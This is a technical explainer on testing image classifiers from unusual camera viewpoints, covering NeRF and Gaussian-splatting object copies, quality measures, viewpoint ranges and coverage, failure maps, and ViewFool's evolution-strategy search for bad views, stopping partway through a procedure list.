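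This is the same sum as before, with $\alpha_i$, the opacity of ellipsoid $i$ at that pixel, in place of $1 - e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}$. The program saves time because it doesn't evaluate a network at millions of points, most of them in empty air. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) reports at least 30 full high-definition frames per second, with picture quality equal to that of the best earlier method. *RadSplat* (2024), which combines Gaussians with a radiance field, exceeds 900 frames per second. The renderer is also differentiable and uses far less memory, which makes it practical to search with camera gradients.

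Gaussian splatting normally starts from the cloud of 3D points that COLMAP produces, whereas a radiance field needs only the camera positions. Using the same COLMAP cameras for both methods, Meza and colleagues built Gaussian copies that were more faithful than their radiance-field copies, with 27.7 dB against 25.9 dB on the nine scenes. They had chosen the radiance-field program for its speed, so a slower one might do better.

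Other recent methods need only a handful of photographs. In *FlexSplat*, Sabbaghziarani, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on objects from more than 1,000 categories to output Gaussians directly. It needs no training on the new object and no known camera positions, and it builds a copy from four photographs in 0.9 seconds. On 250 scanned household objects, the copies averaged 29.7 dB from four photographs, 27.1 dB from two and 21.9 dB from one. The network's own camera estimates were off by about 3 degrees. Adding random errors of 5 degrees to the camera orientations lowered the four-photograph score to 27.6 dB, and errors of 20 degrees lowered it to 21.1 dB, slightly below the single-photograph score.

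| Method | Time to build the copy | Time per render | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NeRF (Mildenhall and colleagues) | 1 to 2 days | about 30 s | 31.0 dB, eight drawn objects |
| Instant-NGP (Müller and colleagues) | 15 s to 5 min | about 17 ms | 31.4 to 33.2 dB, same eight objects |
| Gaussian splatting (PSNR from Meza and colleagues) | minutes | 33 ms or less | 27.7 dB, nine real scenes |
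| Four photographs (Sabbaghziarani and colleagues) | 0.9 s | 2.8 ms | 29.7 dB, 250 scanned objects |

Only the first two PSNR figures are directly comparable. The building times in the first three rows exclude the time spent estimating the camera parameters.

For a new test of a real object, the main reason to use the original NeRF is comparability with older results. Gaussian splatting is the natural default, and Instant-NGP is a good alternative when COLMAP's point cloud has too few points. Copies made from one or two photographs are much riskier. A single photograph of a chair from the front doesn't show what it looks like from behind, so the network fills in the rest based on other chairs. A search for bad views is likely to select views from behind, and the failures it finds there may have little to do with this particular chair. Even so, some later viewpoint searches start from a single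 photograph.

### Deciding whether a copy is good enough

The usual check is to keep some photographs out of the training, render the copy from the same camera positions, and compare. With colour values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the render and the photograph over all pixels and colours. In the set of 100 objects that Dong and colleagues used, PSNR ranged from 24.3 dB for a typewriter keyboard to 43.3 dB for a letter opener. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this corresponds to a typical error of about 15 steps for the keyboard and under 2 for the letter opener. Twenty of the 100 copies scored below 30 dB, among them a mountain bike, a saxophone and a shopping cart. Dong and colleagues kept them all.

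Part of this spread may reflect how much of the picture each object fills rather than how well it was reproduced. PSNR averages the error over the whole picture, and a plain white background is easy to reproduce. If an object fills only a tenth of the picture and the background is perfect, the score is 10 dB higher than it would be for the object alone. This may raise the score of a thin object such as a letter opener. To compare objects, a tester should calculate the score only over each object's pixels.

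A more serious problem is that the held-out photographs normally come from the same walk around the object as the rest, so each lies close to a training camera. They test the copy between neighbouring photographs, but provide very little evidence about views from far below or much closer. Suppose 90 of 100 test views score 33 dB and the other ten, all from low angles, score 20 dB. The average is still a respectable 31.7 dB, but a search for the worst views may well end up at those low angles, because rendering errors can also mislead a classifier.

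A copy can match every training photograph and still have the wrong shape. *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) calls this the shape-radiance ambiguity. Because the copy's colours can depend on viewing direction, a smooth ball around the object could show each training camera exactly the colours that camera recorded. The ball would reproduce all the photographs but look wrong from any other angle. NeRFs mostly avoid this extreme. One likely reason is that the viewing direction enters the network only near the end and with fewer waves than the position, which makes it hard to store a different picture for each camera. A wrong shape is more likely when there are few photographs or they are all taken from one side.

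To test how well the copy renders unfamiliar angles, the tester can hold out a whole region, such as every photograph taken from below a certain height, and report how the score changes with angular distance from the nearest training camera. If the score drops sharply beyond 20 degrees, the tester knows to trust the copy only within that range. After the test, the tester can build the final copy from all the photographs.

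Researchers often report two measures alongside PSNR. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures. These measures can rank methods differently from PSNR. On eight real scenes, Mildenhall and colleagues' method beat an older one by more than 2 dB in PSNR but did slightly worse on LPIPS.

Stern, Sobol and Litany (2025) show in *Appreciate the View* that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can all fail when a method has to fill in unseen parts. They took correct views of scanned objects and repainted regions of them. The valid versions changed only parts that the source photograph didn't show, while the invalid ones changed parts that it did. PSNR was slightly higher for the invalid versions, at 18.7 dB against 18.2 dB, and SSIM and LPIPS favoured the valid ones only slightly.

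The paper's own measure, PRISM, feeds the source photograph, the camera movement and the generated picture into a network built to generate new views, and extracts a list of numbers from the network's internal responses. A small additional network, trained on valid and invalid pictures, then makes these lists similar for valid pictures and different for invalid ones. The score is the distance between the lists for the generated picture and the true one, and it averaged 0.30 for valid pictures and 0.70 for invalid ones. A second version compares whole sets of pictures and needs no true picture of the generated view.

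The separation is less impressive than it looks because the small network had trained on the same kind of repainting. PRISM's correlations with the choices of 40 people were between 0.21 and 0.39, depending on the question, which was better than PSNR on every question but still weak. PRISM is most useful for copies made from one or two photographs, where several versions of the hidden side are acceptable. With 100 photographs of a real object, each view has one right answer, and taking another photograph is a better way to check the copy than any score.

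Even with numerical measures, the tester still needs to look at the renders. A slow virtual flight around the object, including views far from the training cameras, reveals most defects. Floating fragments are bits of false density in empty air, like the haze in the worked example. Without that haze, the pixel would have been a clearly deeper red, (0.72, 0.10, 0.25) instead of (0.77, 0.26, 0.38). Such fragments can go unnoticed from the training cameras but appear in front of the object from other viewpoints. A blurred or smeared underside usually means that the object stood on a table and no camera photographed it from below. Turning the object over for a second round of photographs helps, but the tester then has to mask out the background, because the object has moved relative to it.

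Errors in reflections are subtler. A highlight may stay fixed to the surface as if painted on, or jump as the camera moves past the last training position. Doubled edges are often a sign of errors in the camera positions, and thin parts such as spokes or cables may be missing. If a fragment or a missing handle is visible within the range of views to be searched, that is a good reason to reject the copy and photograph the object again, even if its average PSNR is high.

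## Setting the range of views and covering it

Once the copy renders faithfully, the tester has to decide which viewpoints count and how densely to sample them. Dong and colleagues write a viewpoint as

$$v = [\psi,\ \theta,\ \phi,\ \Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z]$$

The camera starts four units from the object, in the copy's units of length. The three angles rotate the camera, and the three shifts then move it.

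| Number | Bounds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw $\psi$ | −180° to 180° | moves the camera around the object |
| Pitch $\theta$ | −30° to 30° | tilts the picture |
| Roll $\phi$ | 20° to 160° | moves the camera over or under the object |
| Shift $\Delta x$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | moves the camera sideways |
| Shift $\Delta y$ | −1 to 1 | moves the camera nearer or farther |
| Shift $\Delta z$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | moves the camera up or down |

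The angles are named after the axes of the copy, so changing the roll raises the camera and changing the pitch tilts the picture. The distance varies only from about 3 to 5 units, so the object appears at 0.8 to 1.33 times its starting size, and the test hardly covers small or distant objects. A roll of 90 degrees seems to be the level view. If so, half of the range lies below the object, where the copies had no training pictures.

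### How the failure rate depends on the range

Dong and colleagues repeated their search on ResNet-50 with different rotation ranges and no shifts. Their figures are for the bad region that the search found within each range, so they are higher than the failure rate over the whole range would be.

| Yaw | Pitch | Roll | Failures among views from the region found | Failures at the single worst view |
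|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±180° | ±30° | 20° to 160° | 84.25% | 96% |
| ±90° | ±15° | 55° to 125° | 77.27% | 91% |
| ±45° | ±7.5° | 72.5° to 107.5° | 68.57% | 79% |
| ±180° | 0° | 90° | 66.46% | 77% |
| 0° | ±30° | 90° | 59.64% | 64% |
| 0° | 0° | 20° to 160° | 75.21% | 81% |

The range in the third row is a quarter as wide as the full range on every axis, so it has 1/64 of the volume, yet the failure rate fell only from 84.25% to 68.57%. Many objects evidently have views close to the level, frontal one that the classifier gets wrong, although ResNet-50 also misclassified about 19% of ordinary views. Among the single angles, moving the camera over and under the object caused more failures than circling it or tilting the picture.

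### Bounds from where the camera will be

At a minimum, people must be able to recognise the object in the views tested. A test of a particular system also needs bounds based on where its camera will be. Engineers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed to handle.

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) define such a domain for a camera in an aircraft's nose, used to find the runway during landing. They too use six numbers, but start from aeronautical standards. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Its yaw and roll stay within 10 degrees, and its nose points at most 8 degrees down.

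Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, later revised the bounds in *LARD 2.0*. They report that the earlier sampling had produced some unrealistic landings, and they make the permitted angles depend on distance. The aircraft may roll by up to 30 degrees when it is more than 4,500 metres away, but only by up to 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres. They also label a band just outside the bounds so that testers can score borderline views separately.

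The same reasoning works for the warehouse forklift. Suppose a camera hangs 3 metres above the floor, the forklift's centre is 1 metre up, and the horizontal distance between them varies from 3 to 15 metres. The camera then looks down at between 8 degrees (arctan 2/15) and 34 degrees (arctan 2/3). In ViewFool's terms, the roll runs from 56 to 82 degrees instead of 20 to 160. The yaw needs its full range because the forklift turns, and the tilt needs only a few degrees. The viewing angle depends on the distance, so the tester should sample the distance and calculate the angle from it. Sampling the two separately would produce close-up views from low down that this camera can't take.

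The object can also restrict the range. *StereOBJ-1M* (2021), a set of pictures for estimating objects' positions, has no views of a tape measure from below, because the tape measure can rest on a desk only one way up. Some positions within the bounds may be physically impossible. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 30,000 pictures from each of five image sources but kept about 110,000 in total. They discarded many because the camera was inside a hillside or below ground, or because the rendered runway was badly distorted. After such filtering, the tester has to check again which parts of the range still have views.

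A system in use can also meet conditions it was not designed for. Cappi and colleagues cite a standard for automated driving that distinguishes the design domain from the conditions a system may meet in use, which nobody can fully specify. If someone knocks the warehouse camera and it hangs at an angle, a test within the original bounds would not cover its new views. Adding a margin around the bounds takes little extra effort and helps protect against such changes.

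### Grids, even points and random draws

A regular grid is the most obvious way to cover the range, but ten values on each of six axes require $10^6$ renders per object. These take about 4.6 hours with Instant-NGP at 60 frames per second, and 347 days with the original NeRF at 30 seconds per image. The grid is also coarse, because ten yaw values lie 36 degrees apart, while Alcorn and colleagues typically found an error within 8 to 10 degrees of a correctly classified pose. Steps of 10 degrees over ViewFool's ranges give 36 × 7 × 15 = 3,780 orientations, and five values for each of the three shifts raise the total to 472,500 renders.

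A grid of angles also covers the sphere unevenly. In *Measurement of areas on a sphere using Fibonacci and latitude–longitude lattices*, González (2009) compares two ways of spreading points over a sphere. A latitude-longitude grid with steps of $180°/k$ has $2k(k-1)+2$ points, or 614 for steps of 10 degrees. Each ring of latitude then has 36 points, whatever its length, so the points crowd together near the poles. Suppose a classifier fails on exactly the views from more than 65 degrees above the horizontal. Those views fill 4.7% of the sphere but contain 73 of the 614 grid points, so a simple count gives a failure rate of 11.9%. Weighting each point by the cosine of its latitude corrects this to 4.5%.

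The Fibonacci lattice needs no weights. For $2N+1$ points, numbered from $i = -N$ to $N$, with $g \approx 1.618$ (the golden ratio):

$$\text{lat}_i = \arcsin\frac{2i}{2N+1}, \qquad \text{lon}_i = 360° \times \frac{i}{g}$$

The height of the points rises in equal steps, and slices of a sphere with equal height have equal area, so each point represents nearly the same area. Each point is turned about 222.5 degrees from the one before, and because $g$ is irrational, no two points share a longitude. When González used both kinds of points to measure areas, the latitude-longitude grid, even with the cosine weights, had about 40% more error than a Fibonacci lattice of the same size. The error of both falls as $P^{-3/4}$ for $P$ points, compared with $P^{-1/2}$ for random points.

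The number of directions needed depends on how far any view may be from the nearest tested one. The views within an angle $r$ of a direction form a cap that covers a share $(1-\cos r)/2$ of the sphere. For 5 degrees the share is 0.19%, so at least 526 caps are necessary. But round caps must overlap to cover a sphere, and *Five Essays on the Geometry of László Fejes Tóth* (2016) restates a 1943 theorem that raises the minimum to 636. The forklift's band of angles covers 21% of the sphere, which takes roughly 130 directions at that density.

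These counts leave out camera tilt. *Quaternions in molecular modeling* lists sets of orientations that cover all rotations of an object, including tilt. With a set of 648, every orientation is within 21 degrees of a listed one. Getting within 10 degrees takes 7,416 orientations, and getting within 4.7 degrees takes 70,728. Halving the gap multiplies the number by about eight because there are three angles. Covering the shifts as well multiplies it again.

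With random draws, the number of views doesn't depend on the number of axes. If failures fill a share $p$ of the range, $n$ independent views all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If views are drawn uniformly at random, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of landing at least once in a region that fills 1% of the range, and about 3,000 for a region that fills 0.1%. If the classifier is correct on 300 such views in a row, that is good evidence that failures fill less than 1% of the range.

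In a six-dimensional range of views, a box that fills 1% of the volume extends over 46% of every axis, since $0.46^6 \approx 0.01$. A box that extends over a tenth of every axis fills only a millionth of the range, and the tester would need about three million random views to find it with 95% probability. A grid with ten values per axis would be certain to hit it with only a million views. The grid does worse than random sampling when failure depends on only one parameter. Suppose a classifier fails whenever the yaw lies within a band 5 degrees wide. The grid has only ten yaw values, so all million renders may miss the band, whereas 300 random views have a 98.5% chance of hitting it.

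Random sampling also requires choosing what to spread evenly, because evenly drawn angles do not give evenly spread viewing directions. For a camera that does not tilt, drawing the roll evenly between 20 and 160 degrees makes 43% of the views steep (more than 40 degrees from level), although steep directions make up only 32% of the area. Drawing the cosine of the roll evenly fixes this. According to *Learning Orientation Distributions for Object Pose Estimation* (2020), evenly spaced angles also fail to give evenly spread orientations for rotations about all three axes. The simplest remedy in *Quaternions in molecular modeling* is to draw four numbers from a normal distribution and scale the resulting vector to length 1, which gives a quaternion representing an evenly distributed rotation.

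The tester can instead draw views as often as the camera is expected to meet them. The generator of Bougacha and colleagues can draw each number evenly or from a bell curve, and it accepts recorded flight paths, though the team chose even draws for its own dataset. Draws weighted by use estimate how often the classifier will fail in service, but they contain few rare views. If 2% of the warehouse camera's pictures show the forklift from steep angles, 300 draws contain about six of them. Even if the classifier fails on a fifth of the steep views, all six come out right 26% of the time. It is better to oversample the steep views and correct for it afterwards:

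$$\text{failure frequency} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(v_i)}{s(v_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(R(v_i)) \neq y\}$$

Here $q$ is the expected frequency of a viewpoint in use and $s$ is the frequency with which the tester drew it.

### Drawing and reading a failure map

A map over two angles shows where the failures are. To make one, the tester fixes the other four numbers, steps through the angles around and above the object, renders each view, and colours its cell by the classifier's confidence in the right label. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) presents such maps for 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, tested on four networks of the time. The maps cover the full circle and elevations from −10 to 90 degrees in steps of 3 degrees, which took about 4,000 renders per object and network.

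A wide band of low confidence along one edge means the network can't handle a whole type of view, such as the view from above. Small areas of failure inside a confident area are more misleading, because the correct answers around them suggest that the whole area is safe. Hamdi and Ghanem call these small areas "traps" and found them especially in Inception-v3's maps of complicated shapes such as a chair.

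When several networks fail at the same viewpoints, this suggests a shared cause. For cups, Hamdi and Ghanem suspect that ImageNet has few pictures from those angles. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) offer another possible explanation, based on tests with *3DB*, their program for testing vision models on rendered scenes. They coloured each part of a mug's surface by how accurate the network ResNet-18 was when that part was visible, and found that accuracy fell when the inside showed. They suspected that the network relied on seeing coffee in the mug. When they filled the mug with different liquids and kept the viewpoint fixed, the network's predictions changed.

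A rectangular map can mislead because it stretches the views from above, just as a world map enlarges Greenland, and puts neighbouring views at opposite edges. A confidence of 30% in the correct class can still be the highest among 1,000 classes, so the tester should also draw a map of right and wrong answers. A single map also covers only one slice of the range and omits failures at other distances. One remedy is to render 20 random combinations of tilt and shifts for each cell and colour the cell by the share that fails. With steps of 3 degrees, that is about 80,000 renders, or 22 minutes at 60 frames per second.

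Hamdi and Ghanem also gave each network a single score. They grew a rectangle of angles from each of several starting views until the network's confidence dropped, then divided the rectangles' average area by the area of the whole map. ResNet-50 scored 16.79% and Inception-v3 7.92%, although Inception-v3 made slightly fewer errors on ImageNet. The comparison may favour ResNet-50, because Hamdi and Ghanem had kept only objects on which a ResNet's average confidence was high enough.

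### Coverage measures and what they leave out

Several published measures give a single number for how completely a set of views or tests covers a range. The simplest use only directions around the object. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) subtracts the largest gap between neighbouring cameras from 360 degrees, so cameras every 10 degrees score 350. It ignores height, so a single ring of level views scores as well as a full sphere. *Long-tail Internet photo reconstruction* (2026) divides the circle into 36 bins and counts camera positions and facing directions separately. Thirty-six photographs can therefore fill every bin of both kinds but contain only 36 of the 1,296 combinations of position and direction.

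Both measures are meant for judging photographs for 3D reconstruction, but the spread of viewpoints also matters for recognition, at least in training. In *Semi-Automatic Labeling for Deep Learning in Robotics* (2019), an object detector trained on 3,000 pictures from all sides did much better than one trained on 5,000 pictures from half of the viewpoints.

To measure combinatorial coverage, the tester cuts each axis into bins and chooses a number $t$. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses a definition in which coverage is the share of all valid combinations of $t$ bins, each from a different axis, that appear in at least one test. Six axes with ten bins each give 15 pairs of axes and 1,500 pairs of bins. Each view covers 15 of these bin pairs, so full coverage for $t = 2$ takes at least 100 views, compared with a million for the full grid. *Quantitative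 Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) adds weights so that important bins need several tests each.

Testing every pair of values is enough to catch some failures. Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 generally recognised an orange at double zoom but failed at the same zoom in front of one mountain scene, which a test of every pair of zoom and background would catch. Pairwise tests could miss a failure that needs a particular yaw, roll and distance together, so *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) combines them with random sampling. Random views alone also cover pairs well. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 of them cover about 95% of the 1,500 pairs on average, although they reach at most 0.03% of the million cells. Reporting "95% coverage" without the value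 of $t$ could therefore be very misleading.

The coverage figure also depends on the choice of axes. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of tests for models that answer questions about pictures, points out that the strength of the guarantee from covering pairs depends on how the tester divides the inputs into factors. If a tester treats the 636 directions as one factor and five distances as another, full coverage of pairs requires all 3,180 combinations. If the tester instead splits direction into 36 yaw bins and 14 roll bins, it could take as few as 504 views.

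Coverage of an operational design domain usually works with descriptive tags instead of bins. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, count how many recorded traffic scenarios of each type $C$ carry each tag $L$. They divide each count $N_{CL}$ by a chosen target $n$, treat anything above the target as 1, and average over all $K$ pairs of a type and a tag:

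$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{pairs } (C,\,L)} \min\Big(1,\ \frac{N_{CL}}{n}\Big)$$

In a viewpoint test, $C$ could be the object and $L$ a type of view such as "from above" or "close up". The measure covers only what the tags describe. De Gelder and colleagues reached 100% coverage for $n = 10$ with recordings from only six places on German motorways, because their 18 tags described the surrounding vehicles and not, say, the weather. Cappi and colleagues checked coverage by plotting the aircraft's positions in three dimensions, which shows gaps in position but not in the three angles.

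None of these measures counts failures, and researchers disagree about whether that is a weakness. De Gelder and colleagues reject the number of failures found as a measure of coverage because nobody knows how many there are in total. *M³-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, which is possible because the study ran every test in its library and could compare smaller selections with the complete result. A viewpoint tester can do something similar by rendering a dense grid of views for a few objects and checking what share of the failing regions a smaller set finds, which is more informative than the smaller set's coverage percentage.

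### Random views and worst-case search

Dong and colleagues drew 100 random views of each of their 100 objects from the full range. ResNet-50 misclassified 53.98% of them, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a set of patches, misclassified 47.52%. On ordinary views their error rates were similar, at 19.28% and 20.72%, so the two networks differed mainly on unusual views. Rotating the camera raised the error rates more than shifting it did. With rotation alone, ResNet-50 misclassified 51.68% of views and ViT-B/16 misclassified 45.60%, compared with 38.08% and 26.01% with shifts alone.

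These averages estimate how much of the range fails, while a worst-case search looks for any view that fails. Suppose the classifier fails on 0.01% of the range for an object. Three hundred random views have a 3% chance of including a failure, and a tester who saw none would correctly conclude that failures probably fill less than 1% of the range. A search that follows the classifier's loss might find the failing region, and the worst-case accuracy for that object would then be zero. Both results are right, and which one matters depends on the use. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second takes 108,000 in an hour, and if it moved evenly through the range, about 11 of them would fall in the failing region.

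Finding a bad view through search does not show how common such views are. If the search finds none, the result does not bound their frequency as 300 correct random views would, because the search's samples are not independent.

Random views are also the natural baseline for judging a search. Dong and colleagues report that ResNet-50 failed at the single worst view for 98% of objects, but they give no matching figure for random views because, they say, random sampling has no optimal viewpoint. They could have reported the share of objects with at least one failure among the 100 random views. A fair comparison would also use equal numbers of renders. ViewFool renders 5,000 views per object, and 5,000 random views would have at least a 95% chance of hitting a given failing region that fills 0.06% or more of the range.

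## Searching for the worst views with ViewFool

A random test samples the whole range of viewpoints evenly, including the parts where the classifier is always right. ViewFool samples views in batches and moves each new batch towards the viewpoints that misled the classifier most. Dong and colleagues designed it to return a probability distribution over a region of bad viewpoints for each object, instead of a single viewpoint.

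### The objective

Write $p(v)$ for the distribution over viewpoints. ViewFool looks for the distribution that maximises the average loss plus a reward for being spread out:

$$\max_{p}\ \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p) \Big\}, \qquad H(p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[\log p(v)\big]$$

The loss $L$ is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right label. It is 0.5 when that probability is 61%, 4 when it is 1.8%, and 9.2 when it is 0.01%. The loss keeps growing as the probability falls, even after the classifier has chosen a wrong label, so a confident mistake counts for more than a narrow one. $H$ is the entropy, which is larger for a wider distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy relative to the loss.

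Without the entropy term, the best distribution puts all its probability on a single viewpoint. The average loss can't exceed the maximum loss, $\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}[L] \le \max_v L$, and the two are equal only when every draw is a worst viewpoint.

Searching for a distribution of viewpoints is better than searching for a single one for three reasons. Nobody can place a real camera at exactly the viewpoint the search finds. The render also differs slightly from the real object, and Dong and colleagues argue that such differences are unlikely to mislead a classifier in the same way over a whole range of views. They also expect that a search over a wide distribution is less likely to get stuck on a minor peak of the loss.

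Suppose only the yaw varies. The loss is 6 in a 4-degree band, 4 in a separate 60-degree band, and 0.5 everywhere else. The table compares a narrow bell curve centred on the first band with a wide one centred on the second.

| Distribution | Average loss | Entropy | Objective, $\lambda = 0$ | Objective, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Objective, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow band, standard deviation 1° | 5.75 | 1.42 | 5.75 | 5.76 | 7.17 |
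| Wide band, standard deviation 20° | 3.53 | 4.41 | 3.53 | 3.58 | 7.95 |

The wide band is the more useful finding because a camera is far more likely to end up in it, but it scores higher only at the larger $\lambda$. The published setting of 0.01 looks too small to matter here, but it has more effect in practice because of how ViewFool computes its updates.

### Keeping the views inside the bounds

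A bell curve has no limits, but the permitted range does. ViewFool therefore draws an unlimited number $u$ for each of the six axes and squeezes it into the range:

$$v = a \tanh(u) + b, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad a = \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{\max} + v_{\min}}{2}$$

The roll runs from 20 to 160 degrees, so $a = 70$ and $b = 90$. For $u = 0.5$, $\tanh(u)$ is 0.462 and the roll is $90 + 70 \times 0.462$, or about 122 degrees. The roll is 157.5 degrees for $u = 2$ and 159.7 for $u = 3$, and it never exceeds 160. A change of 0.1 in $u$ turns the camera by about 7 degrees near the middle of the range, but by only half a degree at $u = 2$.

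The search adjusts twelve numbers, a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of the six axes. This keeps the method simple, but it makes the axes vary independently. If the failing yaw angles shift as the camera rises, the distribution has to either miss some failing views or include many harmless ones. Describing the correlations between the axes would take fifteen more numbers. One bell curve per axis also can't cover two separate failing regions, a problem that later methods address with mixtures.

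The squeezing also causes a problem for yaw. Angles of −180 and 180 degrees give the same view but lie at opposite ends of the scale for $u$. The search can't cross directly from one end to the other, so if a failing region includes views on both sides of this boundary, the distribution is likely to cover only one side.

### A gradient without differentiating the renderer

To improve the distribution, the search needs to know how the average loss changes with $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Calculating this through the renderer took too much memory, so Dong and colleagues used natural evolution strategies, a family of methods for maximising a function that one can evaluate but not differentiate. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, derive the gradient in a few lines. Write $\theta$ for the parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$, $\pi(u \mid \theta)$ for the probability density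 of drawing $u$, and $L(u)$ for the loss of the resulting picture. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \int L(u)\, \pi(u \mid \theta)\, du = \int L(u)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(u \mid \theta)\, du = \mathbb{E}\big[L(u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u \mid \theta)\big]$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The loss at a given $u$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the bell curve has to be differentiable. To estimate the gradient, the program draws some views, renders and classifies them, and averages $L(u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u \mid \theta)$ over the draws.

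Each draw is $u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The two derivatives are then

$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}, \qquad \nabla_\sigma \log \pi = \frac{\varepsilon^2 - 1}{\sigma}$$

The centre of the distribution moves towards viewpoints with high loss. The distribution widens if those viewpoints are more than one standard deviation from the centre and narrows if they are closer.

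### The natural-gradient correction

Both derivatives have $\sigma$ in the denominator, which makes plain updates unstable. As the distribution narrows around a peak, the steps get larger and the search overshoots it. When the distribution is very wide, the steps are tiny. Wierstra and colleagues demonstrated this instability on $z^2$, one of the easiest functions to minimise. In the median of 1,000 runs, the plain method failed to settle on the minimum, even with a small step size.

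The correction measures a step by how much it changes the distribution instead of how much it changes the parameters. Moving the centre by 5 degrees hardly alters a distribution 50 degrees wide, but it replaces a distribution 1 degree wide with an entirely different one. The same-sized move should therefore count as a small step in the first case and a huge one in the second. Mathematically, the program multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to its parameters. For this bell curve the matrix entries are $1/\sigma^2$ for the centre and $2/\sigma^2$ for the spread, and the corrected derivatives are

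$$\tilde\nabla_\mu \log \pi = \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde\nabla_\sigma \log \pi = \frac{\sigma(\varepsilon^2 - 1)}{2}$$

The steps now shrink as the distribution narrows. The table shows one update of the roll computed from four views, starting from $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ and without the entropy term.

| $\varepsilon$ | $u$ | Roll | Loss $L$ | $L \times \sigma\varepsilon$ | $L \times \sigma(\varepsilon^2 - 1)/2$ |
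|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 103.8° | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.0250 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 116.6° | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.0375 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 127.6° | 1.5 | 0.15 | −0.1125 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 136.5° | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.3750 |
| Average | | | | 0.235 | 0.0625 |

With a step size of 0.1, the centre moves from 0.5 to 0.5235, or from 122.3 to 123.6 degrees, and the spread grows from 0.2 to about 0.206. The program uses four numbers returned by the classifier to shift the search toward steeper roll angles, where the classifier does worse. It needs no gradient from the classifier or the renderer.

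These estimates are noisy. If the loss near the centre follows $3 + 0.3\varepsilon$, the average of $L\varepsilon$ should be 0.3, but with 50 draws its standard error is 0.43, so the centre will often move the wrong way. Subtracting the average loss from every draw first reduces the error to about 0.06 and leaves the expected direction practically unchanged, because $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Wierstra and colleagues also replace the losses with scores that depend only on their rank. This stops one extreme loss from dominating a batch, but $\lambda$ no longer weighs entropy against the actual loss, so the tester has to choose $\lambda$ again.

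Later work still uses the correction. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) starts from the same formula and describes a related method, CMA-ES, as the state of the art for continuous problems. CMA-ES also learns correlations between axes, which would help with slanted regions. Standard CMA-ES has no entropy term, so a tester would have to add one or accept a single point as the answer.

### The entropy gradient and its real weight

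The entropy has an explicit formula, so Dong and colleagues differentiate it directly and add the result to the corrected gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[L\,\sigma\varepsilon - 2\lambda \tanh(u)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\Big[L\,\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon^2 - 1)}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{1 - 2\sigma\varepsilon \tanh(u)}{\sigma}\Big]$$

The entropy term in the first line pulls the centre towards the middle of the range, and the entropy term in the second mostly widens the distribution. The second formula in the main text of *ViewFool* has a minus sign in front of $\lambda$, which would reward a narrow distribution. But the paper's appendix implies a plus sign, and *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, from the same group, uses one.

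The formulas apply the natural-gradient correction to the loss but not to the entropy, so the search doesn't settle exactly at the maximum of the stated objective. The spread $\sigma$ settles where the objective's gradient would be zero if the entropy weight were $2\lambda/\sigma^2$ instead of $\lambda$. When $\sigma$ is 0.12, which corresponds to a yaw spread of about 21.6 degrees near the middle of the range, the effective weight is 1.4 instead of 0.01.

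This probably explains why such a small $\lambda$ has a visible effect. In the objective as written, doubling the spread on all six axes adds about 4.2 to the entropy, which at $\lambda = 0.01$ counts only as much as a 0.04 change in loss. A tester who wants the updates to match the objective can correct both parts, but would then need a much larger $\lambda$ to get the same spread.

### The procedure and its cost

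With the published settings, a search for one object runs as follows.

1. Set the bounds of the six viewpoint numbers, compute $a$ and $b$ for each, and choose a starting $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
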